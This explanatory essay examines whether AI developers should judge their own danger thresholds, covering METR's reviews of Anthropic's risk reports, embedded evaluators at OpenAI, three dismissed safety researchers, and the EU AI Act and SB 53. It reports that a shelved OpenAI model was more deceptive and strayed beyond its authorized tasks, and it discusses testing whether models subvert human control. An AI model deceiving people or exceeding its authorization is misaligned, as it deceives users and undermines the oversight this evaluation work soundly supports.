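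METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In a separate assessment, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), wrote in a letter to a British parliamentary committee on December 4 that the company broadly agreed. This is not quite an admission that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because the threshold concerns AI capabilities as a whole and compares them with a different baseline.

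If a model crossed the threshold and Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up, it would have to delay development until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. After any crossing, it would also need an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covered the model. But the review requirement applies only "if we conclude" that a model has crossed the threshold, so Anthropic's own finding determines whether an outsider must check its work. METR reviewed this report anyway.

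Anthropic can also rewrite the condition, whereas General Motors could not change the legal meaning of a safety defect. Three of the four revisions to Anthropic's policy between February and July 2026 changed how it defines a threshold. The last took effect on July 8, a week before the date of the models that METR reviewed. It clarified that steady or slowing progress would not count as a crossing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic published the change, and the reasoning is defensible because the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. Still, few parties bound by a trigger can change it so soon before applying it.

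### The model OpenAI did not release

Self-judgment has also led a developer to hold back a model despite the expense. Reuters reported on September 28, 2026, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

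This is evidence that a developer can apply its own standards when that means giving up a product launch. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold back a model that deceives its users, and outsiders cannot tell from one shelved model how many others fell short and went on sale. They would need the company's internal test records to calculate how often it follows its standards.

### What outside evaluators can see and publish

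METR had also reviewed another part of Anthropic's August report, in which the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (ones that pursue goals their developers did not intend) as low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had raised the rating to reflect uncertainty, though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low".

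In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of harm from misalignment was low, but for different reasons. They thought it was low mainly because the models lacked the ability to cause such harm, and gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. This difference matters because a risk that is low because models lack ability will grow as they improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

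Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted that review but did neither. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced much wider, "employee-like" access for METR. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

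Those redactions can be extensive. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. When the parliamentary committee asked for the full report, White refused, but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. The public therefore still has to rely on trust, though trusting METR instead of Anthropic is an improvement if METR is more disinterested.

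OpenAI announced its own arrangement on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months examining whether models try to subvert human control and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) that the company's own tests may have missed |
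| Transluce | Spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Assessors who work inside a company can examine models long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that recent incidents arose too early in development for tests of the finished model to catch them.

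The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

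OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. The developer invites the assessors, just as companies choose their own auditors, and none of the assessors can declare a threshold crossed or stop a release.

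### Three dismissals

Embedded assessors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

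The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company needs rules on confidential information, even for staff who work with evaluators. But whatever the reason for these dismissals, employees who are unsure which conversations could get them fired will probably tell an assessor less.

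### What the law adds

The European Union's AI Act gives an outsider a binding say. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. For many models, a rough estimate of the total is

*calculations = 6 × parameters × tokens*

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, just under the line. With 20 trillion tokens it needs 1.2 × 10²⁵ and crosses it. A developer can hardly dispute such a count, but the count measures the scale of the training and not how dangerous the model is.

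The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold. It can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel. The Commission selects the panel's experts, who must be independent of AI developers. The panel can issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at European level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. Unlike WHO's emergency committee, which the Director-General must convene, the panel can issue an alert unprompted, but the Commission does not have to follow its advice.

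A designation is binding, though the EU's courts can review it, and it requires the developer to assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also evaluate a model, require the developer to reduce a systemic risk, or have the model withdrawn from the European market. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can act on a danger that a company denies, but it does not rule on whether the company has crossed its own thresholds.

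California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, leaves developers to judge whether they have crossed their own danger thresholds. Companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that includes their thresholds for catastrophic risk. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

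No California official can declare that a model has crossed a threshold. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, and a court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Each penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to need a framework. A court would also find it hard to overrule a developer's determination if the framework makes the developer's conclusion the test.

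### The developers' case

Developers can argue that nobody else is ready to decide. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the technology is changing quickly. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, criticizes the companies' opaque judgments but supports part of this argument. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standardized claims an auditor could cleanly verify. An outside body with the final word would therefore also have to rely heavily on its own judgment.

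Secrecy is a second reason. Criminals could use details of how a model could help make a weapon, and competitors could use a developer's training methods. These risks are good reasons to limit publication, but weaker reasons to exclude an evaluator bound by confidentiality, as Anthropic's arrangement with METR shows.

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that unconditional commitment in February 2026. Its main argument was that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic writes that the best solution is probably for third parties to decide whether all leading developers'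 safety arguments are adequate, and it does not defend self-judgment as a permanent arrangement.

The competitive argument is a much stronger reason to let a developer decide whether to pause than to let it decide whether its model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic could let METR make that finding and still choose not to pause, as long as it published its reasons.
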